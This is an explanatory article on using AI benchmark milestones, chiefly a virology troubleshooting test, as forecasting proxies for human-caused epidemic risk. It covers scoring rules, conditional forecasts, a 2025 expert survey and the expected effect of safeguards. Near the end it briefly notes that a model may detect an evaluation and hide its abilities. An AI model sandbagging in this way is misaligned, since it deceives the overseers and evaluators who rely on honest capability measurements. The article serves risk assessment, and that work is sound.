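# AI capability milestones as stand-ins for biological risk in forecasting questions

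## Why forecasters ask about AI test results when they care about epidemics

A capability milestone is a stated level of performance by an AI model on a stated task. Forecasters use these milestones to think about biological risk, which here means the risk that people cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, with help from AI. They would rather ask about epidemics directly, but human-caused epidemics are so rare that forecasters learn almost nothing from the results. So they ask questions that will be answered sooner, such as when a model will match expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and treat the answers as evidence about the risk.

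Most of the models concerned are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, and can now also carry out long tasks on a computer. The worry is that such a model could give a would-be attacker advice that once came only from a trained colleague.

### Questions and the rules that settle them

A forecasting question comes with resolution criteria, which are written rules for settling the answer. "Will there be major progress in virology by 2030?" is not yet a forecasting question, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether progress was "major". *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, calls the fix "operationalization", which means writing down a specific way to resolve the question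 so that nobody can dispute the answer later.

A precisely worded question can exclude closely related events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) says this did not count because the models were already out. A forecaster who had correctly predicted that the government would step in would have received no credit.

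### What one quiet year can teach

People care about whether an AI-assisted attack will kill 100,000 people by 2030, but the answer might be unclear even after a terrible outbreak. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme, has written rules for a similar question, *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025). An engineered organism must have caused the outbreak. The programme will look for broad scientific consensus and at least two declarations from suitable sources, or a credible admission by whoever was responsible. Because genetic evidence may be inconclusive, it accepts "highly likely". The question excludes anything that began before it opened, so no finding about the origin of COVID-19 would count. It also excludes organisms that already exist outside laboratories, so the deliberate release of an unmodified natural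 pathogen would leave the answer at "no".

To establish AI's part in the event, investigators would also have to show that the attack would have failed, or never begun, without the model. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models, guesses that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help. Proving that the help was decisive would be hard. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years, even without having to determine whether a chatbot had made the difference.

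Even if all this could be cleared up, the scores would still be nearly useless. Forecasters commonly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so zero is perfect and anything below it is worse. Both are "proper" rules, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, uses a fair die to illustrate a rule that isn't proper. Under this naive rule, someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance does better on average by saying 5%.

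Here is how the two scores treat one forecaster who gives the attack a 0.1% chance and another who gives it 1%.

| | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if no attack happens | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if the attack happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Log score if no attack happens | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Log score if the attack happens | −6.91 | −4.61 |

The two forecasts, 0.1% and 1%, differ tenfold and might justify very different policies, but if the question resolves "no", their Brier scores differ by only one ten-thousandth of a point. Someone who found the forecasters equally credible beforehand should then put 50.2% on the lower one being right. If each repeated the same forecast every year, it would take about 250 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the 0.1% forecaster by ten to one. A single attack would favour the 1% forecaster by the same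 ratio.

In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more severe version of the problem in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better record under the log score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. The figures are so large partly because the imagined questions cover the whole range of probabilities, so F and G agree on 99% of them. Questions only about rare events would distinguish the two much sooner,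 but enough of these are hard to find because the events of interest are rare and slow to resolve.

The scores are also lopsided. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends this by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who has staked everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the penalty gives a forecaster who is unsure between several small probabilities a reason to report the largest.

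They were writing about human extinction, and they think forecasts of it should not guide public policy at all. Epidemics are somewhat easier to forecast because there are past outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks to reason from. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends stating beliefs as probabilities, partly because this lets people track who predicts AI progress well. This is a fair defence of forecasts that resolve soon, but it does little to support a forecast of a rare catastrophe unless that forecast can be tied to something that resolves soon.

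### Asking about something nearer

Forecasters ask a proxy question because its answer is evidence about another question that is harder to resolve. McCaslin and colleagues call the harder one the "ultimate question". In their climate change example, the ultimate question is whether more than two billion people will die or be displaced by 2100, and the proxy is the average global temperature in 2040, which forecasters will know much sooner. Similarly, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs a question about human extinction from AI, in a series that runs until 2100, with four nearer-term indicators.

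In 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative released a series of four questions to help estimate how many people in the world, excluding those working officially for states, could cause a pandemic. Three concern seed funding for biotechnology companies. The fourth, *How many people will earn research doctorates in microbiology and immunology fields* (2025), covers American doctorates between the 2026 and 2030 academic years. The number was 972 in 2021 and 1,092 in 2023. Dull questions like this are useful partly because they are easy to settle, in this case by adding up five figures from an annual government survey. But RAND's researchers wanted to know about virologists, and the survey figures cover microbiology and immunology, a wider field in which many people never handle a dangerous virus.

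Forecasters connect a proxy to the ultimate question with a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic next year at 1%, thinks it would be 3% if AI models had reached a certain milestone, and gives the milestone a one-in-four chance. The forecaster must then put the risk without the milestone at about 0.33%, because a quarter of 3% plus three quarters of 0.33% makes 1%. If the two conditional figures were equal, the milestone would not be a proxy for this forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters questions of this form in a 2025 survey, described in its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The survey's milestones included a virology test.

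McCaslin and colleagues studied how useful a proxy can be, with eight superforecasters among the participants. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research and doesn't imply knowledge of biology. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about what would change their minds on extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. They then measured each question's "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects to change their forecast on learning the answer, allowing for how likely each answer is. A question about a shocking event therefore scores low if the event almost certainly will not happen.

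Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on existing platforms. They were still weak in absolute terms, since even the best question in the comparison was expected to remove only about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction. A question on whether extinction-level pathogens were feasible, which a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists would settle, was expected to remove 1.4%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from eight respondents who made some of their forecasts very quickly. The measure also records how much forecasters expect to change their minds, even if changing them would be a mistake.

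### The parts of a capability milestone

A question about a capability milestone must specify the task, the model and the conditions it works under, the human comparison, the threshold, the date, and who decides the outcome. If any of these is vague, two honest people can resolve the question differently.

The task is often a benchmark, a standard set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The most important one for this subject is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical troubleshooting in virology. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test was designed to differ from an ordinary exam because laboratory work depends on reading ambiguous results, often by eye, and deciding what to do next. People learn much of this in lab meetings and hallway conversations and seldom write it down, so a model that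 has only memorised textbooks ought to lack this tacit knowledge. The task can also be physical. In a wet lab, where people handle biological material rather than work on a computer, researchers can give some participants an AI model and others none. The difference in what the two groups achieve is the uplift.

The conditions include elicitation, which is everything evaluators do to draw out what a model can do, including the wording of the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Elicitation can change a score considerably. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) gives an example from software. The organisers of a forecasting survey had asked for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for its model o3, but using the best of five attempts. The organisers accepted only first attempts, reasoning that a working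 programmer generally has no answer key for picking the best of five. Under their rule, the record at the end of 2024 was 62%.

An AI's test score means little without a human score to compare it with. The expert baseline is that human score and how researchers obtained it, including who the experts were and how they took the test. The threshold is the score the model must beat, such as the average expert's, the best team's, or a fixed percentage. Some thresholds are defined only in words. In *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster tries to estimate when AI will cross several of these, which depend on whether it can give "significant support" to novices or experts. The forecaster wonders what that phrase means, and whether halving the budget or doubling the speed would count.

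A question's closing date matters more when the company it concerns can change the scale before then. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) is about whether OpenAI would, by the end of 2025, rate one of its models "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk before any safeguards. In effect, "High" meant that a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training create a threat of any kind. OpenAI built the models, wrote the scale and did the rating. In April 2025, with eight months to go, it replaced the scale. AI Digest announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous, yet Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with AI Digest after the year was over, records a "yes". The median forecast had been 30%. Whether the forecasters were wrong or the question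 had become void depended on somebody's judgement about whether the new scale was close enough to the old one.

### Two doubts

Even a perfectly written milestone may lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. SecureBio concedes that a high score on a multiple-choice test of textbook biology does not clearly show that a model could coach someone through real laboratory work. The model may have seen the answers during training or learned to spot patterns in tests. Scores can also understate ability. A score is usually a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because a determined user may get more out of it than a standard test run does, and a company that expects a high score to lead to rules has a reason to want a low one.

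The other doubt is whether such a capability would make an attack more likely. Even if a model can troubleshoot experiments as well as a virologist, an attacker still needs materials, practice, time and the wish to do it, and the model may not supply whichever of these is missing. Forecasters who predicted benchmarks accurately have also been wrong about what would follow from them. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same people underestimated AI revenue, which is a real-world consequence, though not a harm. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

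SecureBio defends tests mainly because they cost less than uplift studies. A benchmark takes tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on the next model. An uplift study large enough to be trusted costs millions, and newer models may be out within months of its results. A low score is also somewhat reassuring if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. SecureBio acknowledges that the link between scores and harm is poorly understood and may not be smooth. AI coding tools spread suddenly once they were good enough for many everyday tasks, and it may be impossible to predict where a similar point lies in biology.

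## The 2025 survey that tied a virology test to epidemic risk

In a July 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change if AI models reached certain milestones, and how much of the change safeguards could undo. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, but at 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

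### Who took part and what they forecast

The researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was the largest study so far of expert views on language models and biological weapons. The experts included faculty from highly ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. TIME reported that the institute polled the participants between December 2024 and February 2025.

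Of the 46 experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in wet-lab biology alone. More than three quarters had a doctorate. Most therefore had laboratory experience, but few lacked a prior interest in biosecurity. Someone who attends a workshop on AI and biosecurity probably already thinks the subject is worth worrying about, which may have raised the experts' estimates. The superforecasters provide a partial check on this possible bias, because the institute chose them for their performance in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, not for any interest in pathogens, and their results were similar.

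The event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's summary leaves unclear whether accidental laboratory leaks count, though they probably do. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked almost the same question in a later survey for the institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and counted both accidental and intentional releases.

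The fivefold rise may understate how much AI increases the risk of an attack. Professional laboratories can have accidents without AI, so better AI advice may barely change part of the 0.3%. If accidents made up half of that figure and AI changed only the risk of attacks, the risk of an attack would rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%. However, AI could also cause accidents by leading more amateurs to work with viruses.

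### What the VCT asks of a virologist

TIME reports that safety experts have long seen troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and how to fix it, as a serious obstacle for terrorist groups that want a biological weapon. A chatbot that could troubleshoot for them would reduce that obstacle. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the survey, told the magazine that many more people could gain access to the expertise needed to start a pandemic on purpose.

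SecureBio published the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in April 2025, after the polling had ended. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio recruited virologists to write the questions. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was just under six years. SecureBio found many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, because explaining the project in person worked better than cold emails.

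Sixty-eight contributors submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and contributors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Finally, people without the relevant training tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 have an image and 101 are text only.

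This last round is the main reason to think that the test measures something a web search does not. It shows that an outsider could not find the answer by searching, but the answer may still exist in writing. SecureBio thinks models do well on the test because they have pieced together fragments from papers, online forums and patents. If so, much of the tacit knowledge was already written down, but was too scattered for one person to collect.

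SecureBio partly accepts the objection that anyone able to ask such a detailed question already knows a lot of virology. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the stage where people usually get stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. This is plausible, but it assumes that beginners do get that far, which a written test cannot show.

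The VCT covers virology methods that could be used for good or harm, along with closely related ones. It leaves out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous to include. Its techniques are all standard ones that researchers use every day for good purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, accordingly treats a VCT score as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

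### How SecureBio marks the answers

A person or a model can take the test in open-ended or multiple-choice form, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options with one right answer. So the VCT is presumably not an ordinary exam in which one picks a single answer from a short list.

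Strict marking would explain the experts' score of 22%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives its model's result as "exact-match accuracy" on a related test about laboratory work with human pathogens, for which SecureBio reports a human expert score of 31%. An exact match normally means that an answer earns a point only if it agrees completely with the answer key. If the VCT works the same way, a virologist who recognises two of three causes of a failed experiment scores nothing for that question. Virologists who score 22% could then still give quite useful advice much of the time, so a model that scores 44% need not be twice as useful to someone working in a lab.

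The answer key also depends on human judgement, because each answer is the consensus of a few virologists. The test therefore measures how often someone agrees with that consensus. SecureBio had expected individual experts to agree with the key more often than they did. It also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and it wondered how to measure progress where experts may no longer be a reliable standard.

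The test matters beyond the survey because AI developers use SecureBio's work. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have cited its tests in their model documentation or risk management frameworks. The VCT also came up throughout a US House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on biosecurity and AI.

### The milestones and the forecasts

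Respondents considered thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a given capability. In the memo, the models achieve the result in the first quarter of 2026, whereas in the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study, evaluators perform the test in that quarter. These differ slightly, because a test in early 2026 might reveal an ability that models had already had for a year. Under either reading, attackers would have about two years to use the capability before the forecast year began.

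Some of the milestones were test results, such as matching the top team on the VCT or performing strongly on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The survey also asked about a laboratory outcome, in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus.

The institute charted six of the thirteen scenarios in its summary. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the same 1.5% figure for several other hypothetical capabilities as it does for the VCT. The main results for the median expert are below.

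| What the experts assumed | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

If the yearly risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would mean about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, and 1.5% a year would mean about 14%.

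Oddly, the influenza scenario came out below the VCT scenario, even though half of all non-experts producing a live virus would be a far more dramatic development than a model doing well on a written test. One possible reason is that a model as good as the best virologists could presumably help with many viruses, whereas the influenza scenario concerns only one, and the strain a novice makes might not be able to start a pandemic.

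But the gap may also mean nothing. The median of an even number of forecasts is the midpoint between the middle two, so if all 46 experts answered, 1.25% could be the midpoint between forecasts of 1% and 1.5%. A single expert changing their mind could then have closed the gap. It is safer to treat the two results as the same and conclude that the experts thought either development would make an epidemic several times more likely.

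The "median expert" can also be a different person from one question to the next. For example, on hearing that a model has matched the virologists, three experts might raise their forecasts from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.4%, and from 2% to 3%. The median would rise fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, as it did in the survey, even though one expert's forecast rose fifteenfold and the other two rose by half or less. The published medians therefore show how the middle of the group shifted, but not how much a typical expert's own estimate depended on the milestone.

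### How much the forecasters disagreed

The black lines around each median in the institute's chart show a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how much the median might have differed if the institute had recruited other, similar experts. Readers can easily mistake this interval for the range of the experts' opinions, which can be far wider. With enough respondents, the interval would be very narrow even if they disagreed wildly.

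In the institute's later survey, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the estimates varied widely. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

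Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold effect of the VCT milestone. A forecaster who starts at 0.005% and multiplies it by five arrives at 0.025%, still only a twelfth of the median respondent's estimate before assuming any milestone. The two surveys had different respondents and covered slightly different events, so the spread in the first may have been narrower or wider. Still, a policymaker who wants to know how large the risk is would learn more from finding out which of these forecasters is right than whether a model has passed the test. The survey is better evidence of whether the milestones raise or lower the risk than of how large the risk is.

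When opinions are this far apart, the median and the average can differ widely. TIME attributed the figures of 0.3% and 1.5% to the "average" respondent and expert, but they are medians. If nine forecasters say 0.3% and a tenth says 10%, the median is 0.3% and the average is about 1.3%. Averages of small probabilities depend heavily on the few most worried people, so the institute had good reason to report medians. But medians give little weight to those who think the risk is much higher, some of whom may be right.

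### What the safeguards were expected to do

For the questions about safeguards, respondents assumed that AI had already enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They then forecast the risk with two kinds of measure in place.

The first applies to AI models. Rules would require the most advanced models to be closed, meaning available only through the developer's service, and developers would protect them against jailbreaks, which get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The second applies to companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. Major economies would legally require these companies to screen customers and the sequences they order. When TIME covered the study, the companies were not legally required to check a sequence before making it.

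With both measures in place, the median expert's forecast in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. This removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the forecast risk, or roughly nine tenths. The forecast in the 10% scenario also returned close to the baseline. It makes sense that the two measures would work well together, since one restricts advice, the other restricts materials, and an attacker may need both.

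The 0.4% forecast, however, assumes the whole package of measures. The key findings in the Forecasting Research Institute's memo mention measures against jailbreaking and a legal duty to screen orders, but the memo's fuller account adds a requirement that frontier models be closed. Protection against jailbreaks does little for a model that anyone can download and modify, so a government that introduced screening and encouraged better safeguards, but left open-weight models alone, could not assume that the risk would fall to 0.4%.

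Respondents also assumed that the measures were in place, which leaves open how likely governments are to adopt them and how well they would enforce them. The 0.3% baseline is an average over the ways the next few years might go, including many in which neither measure is in force. A return to almost 0.3% therefore doesn't mean that the measures would cancel nearly all the risk AI had added. If screening also stops attackers who don't use AI, a world with screening and weak AI models would have a risk below 0.3% and would be the fairer comparison.

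### When respondents expected the milestones

Most of the experts thought the capabilities in the survey would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. For the VCT, they forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, and *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030. The conditional forecasts were therefore about a future that most respondents considered unlikely, in which a model did by early 2026 what they expected at least four years later.

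The risk forecasts fit these dates fairly well. A forecaster who holds both median views, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the milestone is met, can give the milestone at most a 20% chance, because a fifth of 1.5% is already 0.3%, which leaves no risk if models miss the milestone. A forecaster who gave it a 5% chance would have to put the risk without it at about 0.24%, making an epidemic more than six times as likely with the milestone as without it. The published comparison of 0.3% with 1.5% slightly understates the effect, since the 0.3% already includes the possibility that models reach the milestone early.

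When the respondents made these forecasts, nobody had compared AI models with the teams. Williams and colleagues ran that comparison with SecureBio because the VCT mattered so much to the experts' estimates. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, two months after the polling ended. The institute thought models had probably also reached the milestone on long-form questions about biological threats.

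## When a capability result is good evidence about risk

When OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists, a forecaster who shared the median expert's views might have concluded that the yearly risk of an epidemic had risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. Whether that conclusion was right depends on how likely the result had seemed beforehand and why the forecaster thought it mattered.

### What one forecaster's numbers imply

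Call the milestone M and the epidemic E. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is an average of the risk with the milestone and the risk without it, weighted by the chance of each:

P(E) = P(M) × P(E given M) + P(not M) × P(E given not M)

With the survey's estimates of 0.3% for P(E) and 1.5% for P(E given M), this rule caps P(M) at 20%. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance, models reach it in 10,000 of 100,000 possible futures, and 150 of those 10,000 contain an epidemic. The forecaster expects epidemics in 300 futures overall, so the other 150 must be among the 90,000 without the milestone. The risk without the milestone is therefore about 0.17%, a ninth of the risk with it.

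The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the milestone counts as evidence, with a ratio of 1 meaning that it is no evidence. The milestone occurs in 50% of futures with an epidemic (150 out of 300) and 9.9% of futures without one (9,850 out of 99,700), and dividing the first percentage by the second gives a ratio of about 5. The forecaster multiplies the odds of an epidemic by this ratio, which raises them from 3:997 to roughly 15:985, or 1.5% again.

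If the survey's two figures stay fixed, the ratio is about 5 no matter how likely the milestone is. The milestone's likelihood does affect how much the forecaster learns if models miss it, and therefore how useful the question is.

| Chance of the milestone | Risk if models miss it | Uncertainty about the epidemic that the answer should remove, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.24% | 3.3% |
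| 10% | 0.17% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 24% |

Milestones that seem nearly impossible or nearly certain make poor forecasting questions. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 90% chance, reaching it can raise their estimate of the risk by at most a ninth, because the estimate already reflects most of its effect.

One person's forecasts must obey these rules, but group medians can break them. Suppose one forecaster puts the overall risk at 0.1%, the risk with the milestone at 1.5%, and the chance of the milestone at 5%. A second gives 0.3%, 0.5% and 50%, and a third gives 2%, 3% and 50%. Each forecaster is consistent, but the medians are 0.3%, 1.5% and 50%, which no single person could consistently hold. The 20% limit therefore applies to a forecaster who personally gives the survey's two figures, and is weak evidence of how likely the 46 experts thought the milestone was.

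P(M) here is the chance of a result by early 2026, the date in the survey's condition. Someone who was sure that AI would beat the virologists by 2032 could still have put P(M) at 5%.

### Choosing milestones by what they would teach

The last column of the table is based on the value of information, a measure from McCaslin and colleagues' "Conditional Trees" study. In hour-long interviews, each interviewee gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. Most built a chain of such events, usually starting around 2030 and continuing into later decades. The researchers offered $1,000 for the best questions.

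When a team turned the suggestions into forecasting questions, it sometimes adjusted a threshold to make the answer less predictable. Superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick judgements, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose thirteen questions for a longer survey, which allowed about twenty minutes per question. The survey software checked the answers against the law of total probability and asked people to revise any that were inconsistent with it.

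The researchers measured the value of information as the expected improvement in the forecaster's log score on the ultimate question. They then divided this by the gain from being told whether the ultimate event will happen, which is the most the forecaster could learn. Dividing adjusts for the fact that someone who is already almost sure has little left to learn.

A question can score well because a "yes" would change the forecast a lot or because its answer is uncertain. The superforecasters gave only a 6% chance that AI would accidentally kill more than a million people without an effective response, but on average this would have multiplied their estimate of extinction risk by 23. They gave a 39% chance that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible, which would have multiplied the estimate by 1.9. The pathogen question got a lower average score, but it was the one they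 most agreed was informative. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such questions do well because they are about whether harm has become possible, not whether anyone would want to cause it, which is harder to judge. Most capability milestones also avoid having to judge intent.

The ratings depend heavily on who gives them. The top score among the 2030 questions came largely from one superforecaster, who gave a 0.5% chance to a scenario in which AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life, but would raise their extinction estimate a hundredfold if it happened. The experts, who were already far more worried about AI, would on average have slightly lowered their estimates if they learned that extinction-level pathogens were feasible. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split. Sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful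 AI, while worried participants cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems safe.

The measure is also weaker when AI moves quickly, because it relies on the forecaster's own estimate of how likely the milestone is. Forecasters who misjudge how soon milestones will arrive will also misjudge which ones to watch. For example, a forecaster who gave the virology result a 1% chance by early 2026 would have expected it to remove only 0.6% of their uncertainty, and might sensibly have dropped it from the list.

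One way to check whether forecasters change their minds when a proxy resolves is to ask them again afterward. Parry and colleagues did this with 65 of their forecasters after a laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no significant benefit. Most of the forecasters had expected more. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

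### Cause or sign

Milestones overlap, so it is risky to combine their separate effects. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about combinations of four alarming events, including the pathogen finding and the million deaths. If all four happened, the group's estimate of extinction risk would rise about elevenfold. Multiplying the four separate effects would give a factor of more than 1,400, which would raise even a 0.1% risk above 100%. A few extreme answers inflate that product, but part of the gap probably arises because the events are signs of the same underlying trend.

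The same problem affects a single milestone, because a conditional forecast doesn't show why two things go together. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* illustrates this with an invented law. A betting market gives a 10% chance that at least 100,000 Americans will buy a pair of Crocs if the president passes the law, and a 5% chance otherwise. The law may still have no effect on sales, because the president might pass it only if sales were already booming. The market can also overstate the effect of a law that works. Suppose the law would add either three or five percentage points, with equal probability, and the president will pass it only if a study finds the larger effect. The market will show a gain of five points, but passing the law regardless of the study would add four on average. The blogger dynomight makes the general point in *Prediction market does not imply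 causation* that conditional probabilities don't imply causation any more than correlations do.

The 1.5% combines two reasons to expect more risk. A model that matches the virologists could raise the risk directly by helping someone who would otherwise have given up. The result could also be a sign that AI is advancing faster than the forecaster had believed, in which case models will soon be better at everything else an attacker needs.

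They lead to different updates. A forecaster might treat the milestone purely as a sign of fast progress. If striking results in mathematics and programming have already convinced them that progress is fast, their estimate should have reached 1.5% before anyone ran the virology test, and a pass should not change it. Their estimate should also change little if a company gets a pass by training a model narrowly on virology, since that shows little about the general pace. Removing virology from the model's training would not reassure them.

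For a forecaster who treats the milestone purely as a cause of biological risk, a narrowly trained model with real skill is as worrying as any other, and removing virology from its training would reduce the risk. AI progress in mathematics is irrelevant on this view. The risk depends on who can use the model, so a pass by an unreleased model should change the estimate very little until the developer releases it.

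The survey's respondents may have treated the milestones as causes of risk, as signs of fast AI progress, or as both. Most of them had to imagine unusually fast progress to picture the result by early 2026. Several quite different milestones also led to the same 1.5% estimate, which would make sense if respondents saw them all as signs of one trend, although people also tend to give round numbers. But respondents thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk if AI enabled novices to make influenza, which makes sense only if they believed much of the danger came from the help itself. The 1.5% probably includes a substantial causal effect, but a forecaster who had already noticed how fast AI was moving should probably have raised their estimate less than fivefold when o3 passed.

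One way to isolate the causal part is to model it explicitly. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary abilities. Another way is to randomise who gets an AI model. The pace of AI progress is then the same for both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Such a trial can measure AI's effect on laboratory success, but not on the number of epidemics.

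### What a pass or a fail can show

The causal reading requires the test to have predictive validity as well as construct validity. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that matters, such as whether people who use the model succeed in the laboratory. The VCT could measure troubleshooting perfectly and still predict little if beginners fail because they are clumsy with their hands or don't notice that anything has gone wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew how much that ability would help a novice in the laboratory.

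According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's approach is to have each test measure one specific capability and to combine tests into a set that covers one route to an attack. Tests closer to a particular harm are more valid, but SecureBio notes that the case for keeping their questions private is also stronger, and outsiders cannot check the quality of a test whose questions are private.

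Failing a test can be much more informative than passing one. Knowledge is only one of the things an attack requires, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) stresses, so a model that has the knowledge may still not make an attack possible. But if an attacker would need to get that knowledge from the model, a model that lacks it cannot help them in that way.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a new model could guide a novice through dangerous work. A model with this ability would pass the test 95% of the time. A model without it would still pass half the time, because the test covers only part of the job. A pass would raise the probability that the model has the ability from 10% to about 17%, and a fail would lower it from 10% to about 1%.

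A fail offers little reassurance if the evaluators test the model poorly. Suppose they use a weak prompt and no tools, so that a dangerous model passes only 60% of the time and a harmless one 30%. A fail then leaves a 6% chance that the model is dangerous. SecureBio adds that a model may notice it is being evaluated and hide what it can do, which nobody can yet reliably rule out.

A developer could reasonably keep some safeguards even on a model that had failed every test. SecureBio argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one. If it is a hundred times worse, precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. In the example, the model that failed the good test is still slightly above that threshold.

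### Four tiers of evidence

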